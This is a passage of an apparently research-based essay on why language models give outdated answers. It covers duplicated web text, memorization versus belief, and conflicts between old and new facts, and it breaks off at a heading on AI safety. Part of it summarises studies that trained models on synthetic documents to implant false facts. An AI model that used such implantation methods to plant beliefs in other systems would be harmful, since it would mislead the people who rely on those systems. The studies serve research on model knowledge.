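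The paper mainly examines how benchmarks age. It tests 19 open models on 12 collections of dated questions and tasks, and tries to predict each model's score for the next year. Predicting from the latest year's score gave errors about a third smaller than predicting from the average of all earlier years. A side result is more interesting for the lag. Two GPT-5.6 models answered questions about news from 2007 to 2020 without access to the articles, and both did better on the later years. News from 2007 has had the longest time to spread across the web, so if the number of copies alone determined what models know, they should have known that news best.

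### More old writing, or a different crawl?

Old text can outnumber new text even without copies, because people have been writing web pages for more than thirty years and every year before the cutoff contributes some. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that 2008 is the year that most often follows the word "in" in OLMo 2's web corpus. This counts mentions, not dates of writing, and a page from 2020 may well discuss the 2008 financial crisis. Still, it suggests that models are trained on a lot of material about the past, most of which may be original.

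This explanation is weak for the Wikipedia test, because an independent article about the Qing dynasty doesn't reproduce Wikipedia's sentences and so should hardly affect which version of a Wikipedia article a model fits best. It is much stronger for questions about facts, since a hundred independent pages can name the same former coach.

Changes in the crawl are harder to assess. In 2017, Common Crawl began to include pages within two links of the million most popular sites. Thomas and colleagues found that the number of distinct hosts doubled that year in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two corpora. A wider crawl should add more text from 2017 onwards and make a corpus newer on average. It can't explain why OLMo 2 fits Wikipedia as of 2018 instead of 2023, though it may be one reason none of these models fits 2016. Losing a large newspaper removes recent text, which has the opposite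 effect. It isn't known how many months either change adds to or takes off the lag.

### How much of the lag comes from copies?

Copies, counting older versions, probably account for most of the lag for Wikipedia's wording. The Pile models matched the date of their Wikipedia version exactly when that version made up most of the copies, but matched it less closely when its extra copies were removed. A model trained on RedPajama would presumably have matched March 2023 if the March 2023 copy had been its only Wikipedia text.

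An older version of a page in the corpus may have been current when the crawler captured it. RedPajama's web data came from five snapshots between 2019 and 2023, and the corpus also included C4, from April 2019, and Wikipedia, from March 2023. Suppose there was one snapshot a year, and each of these seven sources contributed one copy of an article that was current at the time. The copies would date from 2019, 2019, 2020, 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2023. Their median is 2021, two years behind the newest copies, even without any mirrors.

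The model's actual fit was mid-2019. By this rough estimate, about half of RedPajama's lag comes from pooling several years of crawls. The rest would have to come from other causes, such as stale mirrors, extra copies in the older snapshots, or new text being harder to predict. The estimate relies on the simplified median rule and on equal snapshots, so it could easily be off by a year in either direction.

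Falcon-RW comes closest to isolating other sites' copies of Wikipedia, because its builders excluded Wikipedia itself. It best matched a version of Wikipedia about three years older than the end of its web data. But its crawls went back to 2008, so even mirrors that were current when crawled would have put the median date well before 2023. Cheng and colleagues didn't compare each copy's date with its capture date, so it's unknown how outdated the copies already were when they were captured.

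There is no basis for estimating how much copies contribute to outdated knowledge of events. Repeated old text, a shortage of writing about recent events, and the shuffled order of training are all plausible causes of the decline that Fabre and colleagues measured, and there may be others. Of these three, they changed only the order, and the years of the pages changed with it. Testing the effect of copies would require training one model on a corpus with the repeats and another on the same pages, from the same years, without them.

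## Does repeated text make a model believe a claim or only recite it?

The Wikipedia test measures which wording a model predicts, but a model can predict an old sentence without giving the old answer to a question. A model *recites* when it is given the opening of a passage and continues it word for word. It *asserts* a claim when it gives that claim in reply to a question worded differently from the training text. For example, a model is reciting if it continues "Common Crawl truncates pages larger than" with "1 MiB", as an old web page did. It is asserting the old limit if it answers no when someone asks whether a 3 MiB page would fit in the archive whole.

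Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, say that a model believes a fact when it behaves as if the fact were true. A model that can only recite a claim, not assert it, doesn't believe it in this sense.

### How copies affect reciting

In the best-known early measurement of copying, from 2021, Lee and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters each. One was trained on C4 as released and two on versions deduplicated further, one with MinHash and the other with suffix arrays. Each model generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. The researchers counted a token as copied if it was part of a 50-token run that appeared verbatim in the training data.

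After one pass through the data, copied tokens made up 1.926% of the output of the model trained without deduplication, compared with 0.189% when the data was deduplicated with MinHash and 0.138% with suffix arrays. The suffix-array method reduced copying by 93% while removing about 7% of C4's tokens. When prompted with the first 32 tokens of a text that had duplicates in the training data, the model trained without deduplication reproduced the continuation more than 40% of the time.

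Two studies from 2022 found that models recite a sequence more often when the training data contains more copies of it. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) groups sequences by their number of copies, from 2 to 900, and finds a log-linear trend, in which each doubling of the copies adds roughly the same amount to the share that a model can recite. Models did recite some sequences with only a few copies, though rarely. The other study, by Kandpal and colleagues, counted how often models produced a given sequence. According to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a sequence with ten copies came up about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one.

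A thousandfold increase from ten copies is less strange than it looks. To recite a passage, a model has to produce every token correctly, so the probabilities multiply. If extra copies raise the probability of each token from 0.8 to 0.9, the probability of a 50-token passage rises about 360-fold:

0.8^50 ≈ 0.000014

0.9^50 ≈ 0.0052

A short answer, such as a name or a date, involves few such multiplications, so the recitation curves are a poor guide to how quickly copies make a model more likely to give an outdated answer.

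These curves are harder to interpret because texts that naturally have many copies also differ in other ways from texts that have few. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by choosing at random how often each text appeared. They trained models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, and inserted book passages, Wikipedia passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times each. The same number of copies had a weaker effect in the larger corpus, so memorization depends on the number of copies relative to corpus size. The larger models memorized texts from fewer copies.

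Memorization also depended on when the copies appeared in training. The final model did not memorize copies that appeared only in the first quarter, but it memorized those that appeared only in the last quarter more than those spread over the whole run. Developers usually shuffle their web pages, so copies of a 2014 page keep appearing until the end of training and the model has little chance to forget them. This may be one reason why the model trained on crawls in date order, described in the previous section, was more accurate about recent years.

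Wei and colleagues also found that perplexity-like measures can detect repeated text with fewer copies than recitation can. With four copies of a Wikipedia passage, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens assigned the passage a significantly higher probability, but verbatim recitation did not differ until there were 16 copies. The Wikipedia test can therefore detect old versions that appear too rarely in the training data for a model to recite them.

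### How much is an altered copy worth?

Many mirrors aren't exact copies. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much altered copies add to memorization in *The mosaic memory of large language models*. They generated 100-token passages and gave each a 50% chance of being included in the training data. For each passage they included, they also added several altered copies.

After training, the researchers checked how well a model's token probabilities separated the passages it had seen from those it hadn't. They repeated the experiment with exact copies to find out how many it took to get the same result. This gave the value of one altered copy, measured in exact copies:

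| Change to the copy | Value in exact copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| 10% of tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| Order reversed for 10% of token pairs | about 0.53 |
| 50% of tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 0.13 to 0.34 |

The two rows on replaced tokens cover four models, including Gemma-2B and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The other rows cover only GPT-Neo.

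The value of a copy depended much more on shared wording than on shared meaning. When Shilov and colleagues replaced 10% of the tokens with random ones, each copy was worth 0.54 of an exact copy. Choosing tokens that fit the context raised this to 0.65, but replacing five more tokens per passage in the same way lowered it to 0.52. Among the paraphrases, GPT-4o's were worth the most and also shared the most four-token sequences with the original.

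These figures make the gaps in deduplication look more serious. By the earlier calculation, an article with one word in ten replaced has about a 1% chance of matching its original under FineWeb's MinHash settings, so ten such copies would nearly all survive deduplication. If the results for 100-token passages carry over to articles, those ten copies would increase memorization as much as about six exact copies.

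But this applies only to the wording the versions share. If an editor changes only "1 MiB" to "5 MiB" in a paragraph, both versions help the model memorize the rest of it, but each supports only its own number.

Altered copies are common even in deduplicated corpora. Shilov and colleagues picked 100 sequences that each occur about 1,000 times in SlimPajama, a deduplicated version of RedPajama, and searched 5% of the corpus for similar text. Scaling the counts up to the whole corpus gives about 4,000 altered copies of each sequence within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Some of these are separate texts that share a template, such as Wikipedia articles on French communes, rather than old versions.

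Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye reported in *Mosaic Memory* (2024) that 10% of the repeated sequences in the Pile have as many lightly altered copies as exact ones. In curves based on naturally occurring duplicates, part of the effect attributed to exact copies may therefore come from altered ones.

Larger models may respond more to meaning than the small ones in these experiments. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, pages with the same meaning produced more similar gradients in more capable models, even when one page was a Chinese, French or German translation of an English original. In weak models, a document's gradient was often no closer to its translation's than to an unrelated English page's. A French translation will hardly help a model recite the English wording, but similar gradients suggest that it could teach much of the same content.

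### Invented facts as copies and as paraphrases

Researchers often test whether a model asserts a claim by using invented facts, which it can't have learned elsewhere. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues resumed pretraining OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and added passages about fictional subjects, such as a government of Mars. They included each passage ten times, once every 100 training steps, either in identical words or in a new paraphrase each time. (A step is one adjustment of the model's internal numbers.) In a third condition, they included each passage only once. Ordinary training then continued to step 2,000.

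The researchers tested the model on three kinds of unfinished sentence: some taken straight from the passage, some that reworded a sentence from it, and some that required the model to combine several of its statements. The first kind tests whether the model can recite the passage. The other two come closer to testing whether it asserts the claim, although the researchers measured the probability it assigned to the right ending, not whether it would give that ending as an answer.

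Identical copies produced larger immediate gains than paraphrases on all three kinds of test sentence, including the reworded ones, so they did more than teach the model to recite. But those gains faded faster, and by step 2,000 they were about the same as the gains from paraphrases.

Chang and colleagues found that the share of the gain that the model retained, R, fell with the logarithm of the number of steps since the last exposure:

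R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a log(t₂/t₁)

In a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on 500 billion tokens, the forgetting rate *a* for exact sentences was 0.25 after training on identical copies and 0.21 after training on paraphrases. The gap was smaller for reworded sentences, at 0.25 against 0.23. In a model already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, the rate for reworded sentences was 0.21 either way. Training on paraphrases may slow forgetting slightly, but not in every case.

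### Why experiments disagree about paraphrases

Allen-Zhu and Li found a much larger benefit from rewording. In their experiment, paraphrasing raised the share of biographical facts that a model memorized from 9.7% to 96.6%. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) trace the disagreement to batch size, the number of text sequences a model processes in each training step. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 sequences, while Chang and colleagues used 2,048.

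To test this, researchers trained OLMo 2 models on documents published after the models' training data ended. In a 7-billion-parameter model with a batch size of 64, identical copies helped for about 20 exposures. After that, the model overfitted and its performance on questions that required inference dropped sharply. Rotating through the original and nine paraphrases sustained the improvement for about 40 exposures. At a batch size of 256, identical copies did nearly as well as paraphrases on inference, probably because the other text in each batch also limits overfitting.

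Developers generally pretrain with large batches, so the large-batch results are more relevant to mirrors. In the most realistic test, Lee, Huang and colleagues resumed a 7-billion-parameter model's pretraining with its original data and a batch size of 1,024. For 100 steps, they added text about the documents in different forms, keeping the amount the same. They rewrote the documents as blog posts, textbook chapters and questions with answers.

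| Text added | Log-probability of a phrase from the original | Factual questions right | Inference questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −16.3 | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Identical copies | −10.0 | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and nine paraphrases | −10.3 | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Original, paraphrases and rewrites | −9.6 | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Rewrites only | −12.0 | 42.3% | 50.9% |

(A log-probability closer to zero means that the model considers the phrase more likely.)

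This experiment separates reciting from asserting better than the others. Training only on rewrites raised the probability of the original phrases the least, but it led to the most correct answers. Identical copies raised that probability more but improved accuracy on factual questions by only 2.9 percentage points. Paraphrases did no better than copies, so changing the words isn't enough. The benefit seems to come from explaining the material in a different way.

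The rewrites contained the answers less often than the originals and paraphrases did, so more frequent answers don't explain the result. A weakness is that the model saw the documents at all 100 training steps, whereas a page's mirrors would be scattered over perhaps a million.

The *Hubble* models are closer to real conditions because they were trained on the copies over a full training run. With 16 copies of an invented person's biography, the 8-billion-parameter model almost always filled in a missing detail when the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but it was considerably less accurate when the prompt contained only the person's name. Wei and colleagues also trained a version of the model on paraphrased biographies. When the biographies were repeated many times, this version answered the name-only prompts more accurately than the model trained on exact copies.

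### Stating a fact and using it

A model can state a fact and still fail to apply it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on invented facts, such as that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some models saw each fact as a single statement, repeated in two formats. Others saw 24 different examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

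The researchers graded the answers in two ways. When asked whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen, a model got credit under lenient grading just for saying that the metal melts when cooled below −10 °C. Strict grading required the conclusion that the vessel would melt. Lenient scores were 26 to 28 points higher than strict ones after training on repeated statements, but only 3 to 4 points higher after training on varied examples.

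More repetition didn't close the gap. When O'Neill and colleagues extended the repeated training to 192 steps, the models still didn't consistently get better at applying the facts. In another test, using 24 varied prompts that asked the model only to recall or reword the fact cut the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points, so varied wording helped even without worked examples.

They then taught a model 20 facts in a row. When they used repeated statements, it correctly answered 1% of strict questions about the first 19 facts, compared with 46% when they used varied examples. A follow-up experiment showed that this difference depended almost entirely on how they had taught the later facts. Repeated statements seem to damage what a model learned earlier more than varied examples do.

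In 54 cases, a model taught with repeated statements later failed every question about a fact, but the statement itself still kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had gained in training. This is a reason for caution about the Wikipedia test, since a model can assign a high probability to an old sentence without ever asserting the claim in it.

These results come from fine-tuning on one example at a time, where overfitting is most severe. They are good evidence that a model can state a fact without using it, but this gap is probably smaller in pretraining.

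### How many documents does a false fact need?

Sutradhar and Roger tried to train a single model to believe any false fact that appears in a marked part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about 40 false facts, placing the relevant fact before each document and varying the number of documents per fact. They then put 80 new false facts in the prompt and measured how often the model acted on them without mentioning where they came from. Because the test used new facts, the experiment doesn't show how many documents it takes to implant one belief.

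| Documents per training fact | Belief rate for new facts |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.28 |
| 500 | 0.32 |

(The text of the paper gives 0.08 as the rate with one document per fact, but its table gives that figure for the untrained model.)

The model had never trained on the test facts, so these rates measure how well it learned a general tendency to accept facts from its prompt. That tendency depended much more on the number of different facts. With 100 documents per fact, the belief rate on simpler questions rose from 0.65 with 100 facts to 0.86 with 10,000.

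A language model wrote the documents as news articles, textbook passages and other types of text, in six registers and three lengths, so they weren't copies either. Some stated the fact outright and others assumed it. The small gain from 100 to 500 documents therefore suggests that even varied documents have diminishing returns, at least for this habit, but it isn't direct evidence about mirrored pages.

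For comparison, Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 models in the usual way, each on 10,000 varied documents about a single false fact. When users challenged the models, these acted on their facts most reliably. The researchers didn't try this training with fewer documents or with 10,000 copies of one document.

### What are 100 mirrors worth?

A paraphrase of a page adds only 0.13 to 0.34 times as much to a model's ability to recite that page as an exact copy does. If these effects simply add up, it would take roughly 300 to 770 paraphrases to match 100 exact copies.

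One hundred independent restatements probably make a model more likely to assert a claim than 100 copies do, though it isn't clear by how much. Paraphrases had little or no advantage over copies in large batches, so the restatements would have to differ in more than wording. They usually do, because independent authors explain a claim for different readers, answer questions about it and mention it in passing. Lee, Huang and colleagues found a similar benefit when they replaced the generated rewrites with explanations that people had published on the web, but they tried this with only two documents.

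There is no single number of copies beyond which more copies stop mattering. Recitation increases with the logarithm of the number of copies, a trend that covers up to 900 copies, so going from 10 copies to 20 matters much more than going from 500 to 510. In small-batch training, extra copies stopped making the model more likely to assert the claim after about 20 exposures, but that limit came from overfitting and probably doesn't apply to mirrors scattered through a large corpus.

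Copies may have their largest effect on obscure claims. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model never learns a fact if the gaps between exposures are so long that it forgets each one before the next. A claim on a single page may appear too rarely to be learned, while 100 mirrors of the page could make it frequent enough. A well-known claim would already be frequent enough without them. The suggestion is a hypothesis based on forgetting rates, and the experiments used invented facts that had no newer version to compete with.

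AI rewriting could make old pages more influential than mirroring does. A site that turns a 2019 article into a blog post and a list of questions and answers produces text similar to the kind that worked best in experiments by Lee, Huang and colleagues. They also compared 11 ways of generating the rewrites and found that stronger generators didn't produce more effective ones. One of the smaller models, gpt-oss-20B, had the least knowledge of the subjects, yet its rewrites led to the highest accuracy. Bulk rewrites of outdated articles by a cheap model may therefore spread their claims more than the same number of exact copies would.

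## When old and new versions disagree, which one does the model give?

Unlike an invented fact, an outdated fact usually has a conflicting version in the training data. Suppose 12 documents in a corpus name a company's former chief executive and three name the current one. The documents are undated and identically worded apart from the name. The frequency rule from the first section gives 12/15, or 80%, as the best probability for the old name.

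What a user sees also depends on how the software turns probabilities into text. If it draws at random according to the probabilities, it gives the old name 80% of the time. If it always takes the likeliest option, which is called greedy decoding, it gives the old name every time. A setting called temperature, T, covers the range in between:

share of old answers = 12^(1/T) / (12^(1/T) + 3^(1/T))

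The model gives the outdated answer 80% of the time at temperature T = 1 and 94% of the time at T = 0.5, and the share approaches 100% as T approaches zero. At low temperatures, the three current documents can therefore have no visible effect on the answers, even though the model has learned from them.

The result changes if the 12 old documents disagree with each other. If they name six former chief executives, two documents each, the current one has more support than any other name. Greedy decoding then gives the right answer every time, although that answer's probability is still only 20%. Mirrored copies of a page, by contrast, all give the same old answer.

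### Llama 2 and the answers of 2019

*Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) explored earlier the idea that a model can hold a newer answer than the one it gives. The researchers built 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and a program took the answers from the tables. When the researchers checked 200 of the questions by hand, 185 were correct.

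They scored each model by the overlap in words between its answer and the right one for a given year, on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama 2's training data ran to September 2022, but the model did best on the answers for 2019. Its largest version, with 70 billion parameters, scored 17.2 against the answers for 2022 and 55.9 when the right answer for any year since 2000 counted. Many of its mistakes were therefore correct answers for another year. (The second score is also easier to get by luck, since the average question had about 16 different answers.)

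Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers, without mentioning the year. They chose questions the model already answered correctly in some of ten attempts, to bring out existing knowledge instead of adding more. On test questions from other Wikipedia pages, the score for 2022 rose from 17.2 to 27.9, a gain of 62%. Putting the year and five example answers in the prompt did almost as well, at 27.4.

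Two further results suggest that the model held several versions of the same facts. Fine-tuning on answers from random years gave it practice with this type of question but didn't move it towards recent answers. Fine-tuning on answers from 2010 raised its score for 2010 to as much as 2.8 times the original.

The study doesn't show why the peak was in 2019. Zhao and colleagues suspect that recent facts were rarer in the pretraining data, but they didn't examine the data. Either old copies or a shortage of recent writing could explain the peak, which resembles the old effective cutoffs in the Wikipedia test.

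*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) tries to teach a model new answers while keeping the old ones for questions about the past. It starts with a model further pretrained on both, then trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. When the question named the period, the model's score on old facts rose from 0.782 to 0.954 out of 1. But the standard form of this training lowered the overall score to 0.738, because most of the pairs differed only in style.

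### New office-holders that a model doesn't name

Some outdated answers don't involve a choice between versions. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) separates answers that went out of date after a model's training from answers that were already wrong when training ended. For example, a version of Llama 2 named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024. Wolf left office in January 2023, so the model couldn't have learned about his successor's term. It also gave Toshiba as the owner of the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, when Sharp owned it. Extra copies of old text could explain the second mistake but not the first.

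Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate cases where a model has learned the new answer but still favours the old one in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*. They collected 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024 from the Wikidata database, covering heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. They tested four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, none of them tuned for chat.

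For each change of officeholder, they asked the model who holds the office and compared the probabilities it gave to the old and new names. They repeated this with a date in the question, such as "As of 2021". They counted a case as a conflict if the old name was more probable without the date and the new name was more probable with it.

The old name was more probable than the new one in 53% to 54% of all records. To calculate the conflict rate, the researchers kept only records in which the new name had an average probability of at least 5% per token when the question included a date. Between 28% and 66% of records met this threshold, depending on the model, and 4% to 10% of those were conflicts. When the researchers put a short date prefix before the ordinary question, the new name was more probable than the old name in 61% to 81% of the conflicts.

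These rates are hard to compare because each has a different denominator. For Llama 3.1 8B, they correspond to roughly these counts:

| Group of records | Number |
|---|---|
| All changes of office-holder | 8,746 |
| Old name more probable without a date | 4,700 |
| New name plausible with a date | 5,780 |
| Conflicts among those with a plausible new name | 596 |
| Conflicts that the short date prefix resolved | 480 |

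A model that knew nothing about either person would favour the old name about half the time, so 54% is close to chance. Some of the changes also happened after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have learned the new names from it.

The conflict rate could be too low because it leaves out cases in which the model has learned the new name but favours the old one so strongly that a date doesn't help. It could also be too high, because a name can pass the 5% test even if the model hasn't learned who holds the office, since the rest of a common name is easy to predict from its first part.

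The 61% to 81% figure needs similar caution. By definition, one wording of the date resolves every conflict, so we would expect another wording to resolve some of them too. The more surprising result may be that such a small change in wording left 19% to 39% of them unresolved.

Hossain and colleagues compared two supplied names, so these figures don't measure how often a chatbot would answer a question with an old name. When the researchers let the models write freely, the output often contained no name.

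### What a date changes

*Specialists Learn Faster* (Zhao and Zhu, 2026) helps explain why a date in the question can change the answer. Zhao and Zhu generated biographies of 25,000 fictional people whose jobs and other details changed between 2000 and 2024, then trained small models on the same records in either chronological or shuffled order. In the dated version, each record began with its year. The models trained in chronological order did well on the latest records they had read and poorly on other years. The models trained in shuffled order did reasonably well on every year if the question named it.

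The difference comes from how much the year helps with prediction. Let I be the person and the detail in question, Y the year, and V the answer. The amount by which knowing the year lowers the best possible average loss is:

R = MI(V; Y | I)

MI stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the 12-against-3 example, the best average loss without dates is 0.50. If every document had a date that settled which name was right, the loss could fall to zero, so R would be 0.50. In shuffled training, the model can therefore lower its loss substantially by using the date. In chronological training, neighbouring records about a person usually agree, so R is close to zero and learning what the year means lowers the loss very little.

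Web pages are shuffled too, but many of their sentences have no date nearby. Dated sentences let a model keep the old and new answers apart, as the first section noted. An undated question lacks that cue, so how often each answer appeared in training matters more. This is an inference from the synthetic biographies, though it fits the finding that a date helps.

Asking for the current answer helps much less than giving a date. When Hossain and colleagues told the models to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact, the models gave the new name in only 15% to 42% of the conflicts. This may be because pages from every year use the word "current" to refer to the time they were written.

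Telling a model today's date may not be enough either. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested 351 years in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. A small OLMo 2 model trained to use such prompts named the right year 95% of the time when asked, but its choice between "was" and "will be" matched that year only 2% of the time. The best model tested, Qwen 3.5 27B, reached 53%. The verb test doesn't measure facts, so the failure might not extend to the names of office-holders.

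A model might also be able to use the order in which it learned things. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on six sets of invented names, one after another. The model's average activations for the six sets lay along a straight line in training order. With a little extra training, the model could report with about 80% accuracy when it had learned about a name. But training order has little to do with the date of the text once a developer shuffles the crawls.

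### Is frequency really the cause?

Hossain and colleagues suggest that old names win because they appear more often in the training data, but they tested this only indirectly, by comparing models of different sizes and families. They didn't count how often each name appeared, and nobody outside the developer could do that for most of these models.

Some of their results fit the frequency explanation. Conflicts were most common for heads of state, whom people write about often. In the three larger models, conflicts peaked for changes in 2020 and 2021. Recent successors have had little time to accumulate mentions, but that would be true even if old pages had no copies.

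Hossain and colleagues also looked at which changes caused conflicts in more than one model. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B shared 193 conflicts, while the two Qwen models shared only 38, despite having the same training data. The researchers take this as a tentative sign that the recency of the data matters more than the model family, but the comparison provides little evidence about recency because Mistral and Llama had more conflicts to begin with. By the study's own counts, chance alone would give about 38 shared conflicts for Mistral and Llama and 8 for the Qwen models, so both overlaps are about five times what chance would produce.

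*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested the effect of frequency more directly by training models further on two competing candidates and varying how often each appeared with the relevant keyword. Training restarted from the same checkpoint for each ratio, so only the exposure differed. In all nine combinations of model and random seed, the model moved towards the candidate with more exposure. The effect was about ten times as strong in Ministral as in Llama, so the same frequencies can have different effects in different models. However, the candidates weren't old and new versions of one fact.

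*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compares 31 models and reports that, even when the new answer is in the prompt, they tend to give the memorised answer more often if the subject is common in the training data. Larger models also tend to give the memorised answer more often, though model families vary a lot. Pasting a correction into a prompt may therefore work least well for the best-known subjects.

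### Changing the mix

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, measured how the ratio of two versions of a fact in training texts affects a model that has already learned one of them. They further pretrained Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) on texts about 52 well-known facts, such as the capital of France. Some texts gave the right answer, and the rest gave a plausible wrong one, written as news, encyclopedia entries, forum posts and so on.

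| Share of texts with the wrong answer | Wrong answers | Wrong answers among clear ones (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | 7–13% |
| 50% | 27–33% | 39–47% |
| 90–100% | over 55%, up to 64% | 79–91% |

(The paper's abstract gives the 55% figure for shares of 50% and above, but the detailed results show about 30% at a share of 50%.)

The last column excludes unclear answers, assuming they made up 30% of the total at every ratio, though the share usually ranged from 25% to 35%. With that adjustment, the answers follow the mix fairly closely, as the frequency rule predicts. At an equal mix, the models still gave the answer they had learned before slightly more often.

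For outdated knowledge, the established answer would be the old one, and the texts with the "wrong" answer would be those reporting a change. If the analogy holds, a model may not usually give the new answer even when new text makes up half of its training text about a subject during an update. The analogy is loose, because the training text for these models covered only the 52 facts, while a real update covers millions of subjects.

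When a model changed its answer, it often kept the old one over many checkpoints and then switched within a short stretch of training. This may be partly because Churina and colleagues scored each question by which of the two answers was more probable. A rise in an answer's probability from 49% to 51% would look like a sudden switch under this scoring, as it would to a user of greedy decoding.

### Formal text and the majority

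Some documents influence a model more than others. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each of them two contradictory biographies in different styles. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on equal numbers of texts in each style, then checked which version of a fact the model assigned a higher probability in a short test sentence.

The newspaper version beat the novel version in 63.9% of test sentences and the social media version in 60.7%. Correctly spelled text beat misspelled text in 59.5%. The preference for newspapers over novels was just as strong when the test sentences were in the style of a novel, so it didn't come from a simple match in style. Two Chinese models also favoured newspaper style over social media. Among the Pythia models, the preference grew with size.

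Li and colleagues think that models learn to favour features that usually appear in texts that agree with other texts. To test this, they attributed the biographies to an invented publication, *Global News*, with a volume number below 1,000 for one version and above 1,000 for the other. For some people, they added more texts in a neutral style that supported one version. For the rest, each version appeared only once. When the extra texts mostly agreed with one range of volume numbers, the model also favoured that range for the people without extra texts. When the extra texts supported both ranges equally, it showed almost no preference.

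They could also remove the preference for newspapers over novels by giving both styles equal support, and reverse it by giving novels nine supporting texts for every one supporting newspapers.

The volume numbers are the most relevant to outdated text because they serve as a proxy for age. If most documents about a subject are old and agree with one another, a model might learn to associate other signs of age, such as an old product name, with the majority view. It could then favour the old version of a claim even when equally many documents support each version. Nobody has tested this in pretraining, and Li and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to real data.

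The preference for formal text could favour either the old or the new version. It gives a mirrored encyclopedia article an advantage over a forum post that corrects it. But newspapers are the first to report a new prime minister, so in that case the formal style favours the current answer.

### Why consistent errors survive

In Krestnikov's experiments, the advantage of correct answers depended largely on whether the false answers agreed. His small models somewhat favored correct solutions over random errors but, with one exception, not over errors that followed a single rule.

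Correct solutions kept their advantage even when random errors outnumbered them. With four different random errors for every correct solution, a model that matched frequencies would give the correct one 20% of the probability. His 86-million-parameter model gave it 36%. That would usually be enough for greedy decoding to choose it, because the remaining probability is split among the errors.

Consistent errors don't split in this way. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, a very small model assigned the false answer a higher probability in 72% of pairs. When 80% did, the same ratio as 12 documents against three, the figure rose to the 90% given in the first section. A model that matched the frequencies perfectly would favour the false answer in every pair, so the measured rates are somewhat lower than the frequencies alone would predict.

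Errors can compete with correct answers even when they don't follow one simple rule. In another experiment, Krestnikov started from a list of about 17 possible wrong answers for each problem. In one corpus, he chose among them at random. In another, he chose based on the last digit of a number in the problem, a pattern a model could learn. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters assigned the correct answer 55% to 57% of the probability against the random errors but only 43% to 45% against the predictable ones.

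This doesn't show that the models had come to prefer the false system, because they may only have become less sure of the correct answer. In the 474-million-parameter model, the correct answer still held 65% when compared only with the wrong answer that the corpus used. Krestnikov has also withdrawn his earlier claim that models favour whichever system has the shorter description, because two experiments designed to show this turned out to measure something else.

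He found a similar result with ordinary prose. He replaced names in half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs according to one fixed scheme, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models with up to 86 million parameters assigned the true version a higher probability in only 46% to 49% of pairs, so training on the mix gave them no preference for true text over consistently altered text.

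### Does an old framing behave like a consistent error?

Nobody has run these experiments with framings, so the answer is an inference. An old framing probably does behave like a consistent false rule in the most important respect, which is that its parts predict each other. Once an introduction to web search has divided the subject into hand-made directories and keyword engines, the next paragraphs will probably describe directories and then keywords, with examples from the same period. This makes an old framing easy for a model to predict, unlike random errors, which the model is less likely to give because it can't predict them.

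A model predicts each sentence from the ones before it, so the framing of the first sentence can carry through the rest. Suppose 80% of introductions in a corpus use the old framing, and a model writes five-sentence introductions in which each sentence could follow either framing. If the first sentence settles the framing, 80% of the model's introductions will use the old one throughout, and with greedy decoding all of them will. If the model instead chose the framing separately for each sentence, only 33% would use the old one throughout (0.8^5), and most would mix the two.

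An old framing may be even harder to displace than an old fact. The false rules in Krestnikov's corpora contradicted the correct solutions to similar problems, but every sentence in an outdated introduction may be true. Office-holders also change on specific dates, which a question can mention. A framing usually fades over several years, while respectable authors use both the old and the new one, so it is less clearly tied to particular years in the text.

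But support for a framing may be more divided than support for a single rule, because different writers word the framing differently and emphasise different parts of it. Newer texts can also describe the old framing and explain why people abandoned it, whereas the old texts predate those explanations. Such a passage repeats the old framing, but it can also lead the model to associate that framing with the past. I expect this to help most when the user's question mentions a year or asks how the field has changed, and least when the user just asks for an introduction.

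## What does this mean for fast-moving fields such as AI safety?

It is hard to judge whether an introduction to AI safety is out of date. Software and medicine also change quickly, but their authorities announce what has changed and when, so researchers can check whether a model gives the old advice or the new.

### Old functions in new code

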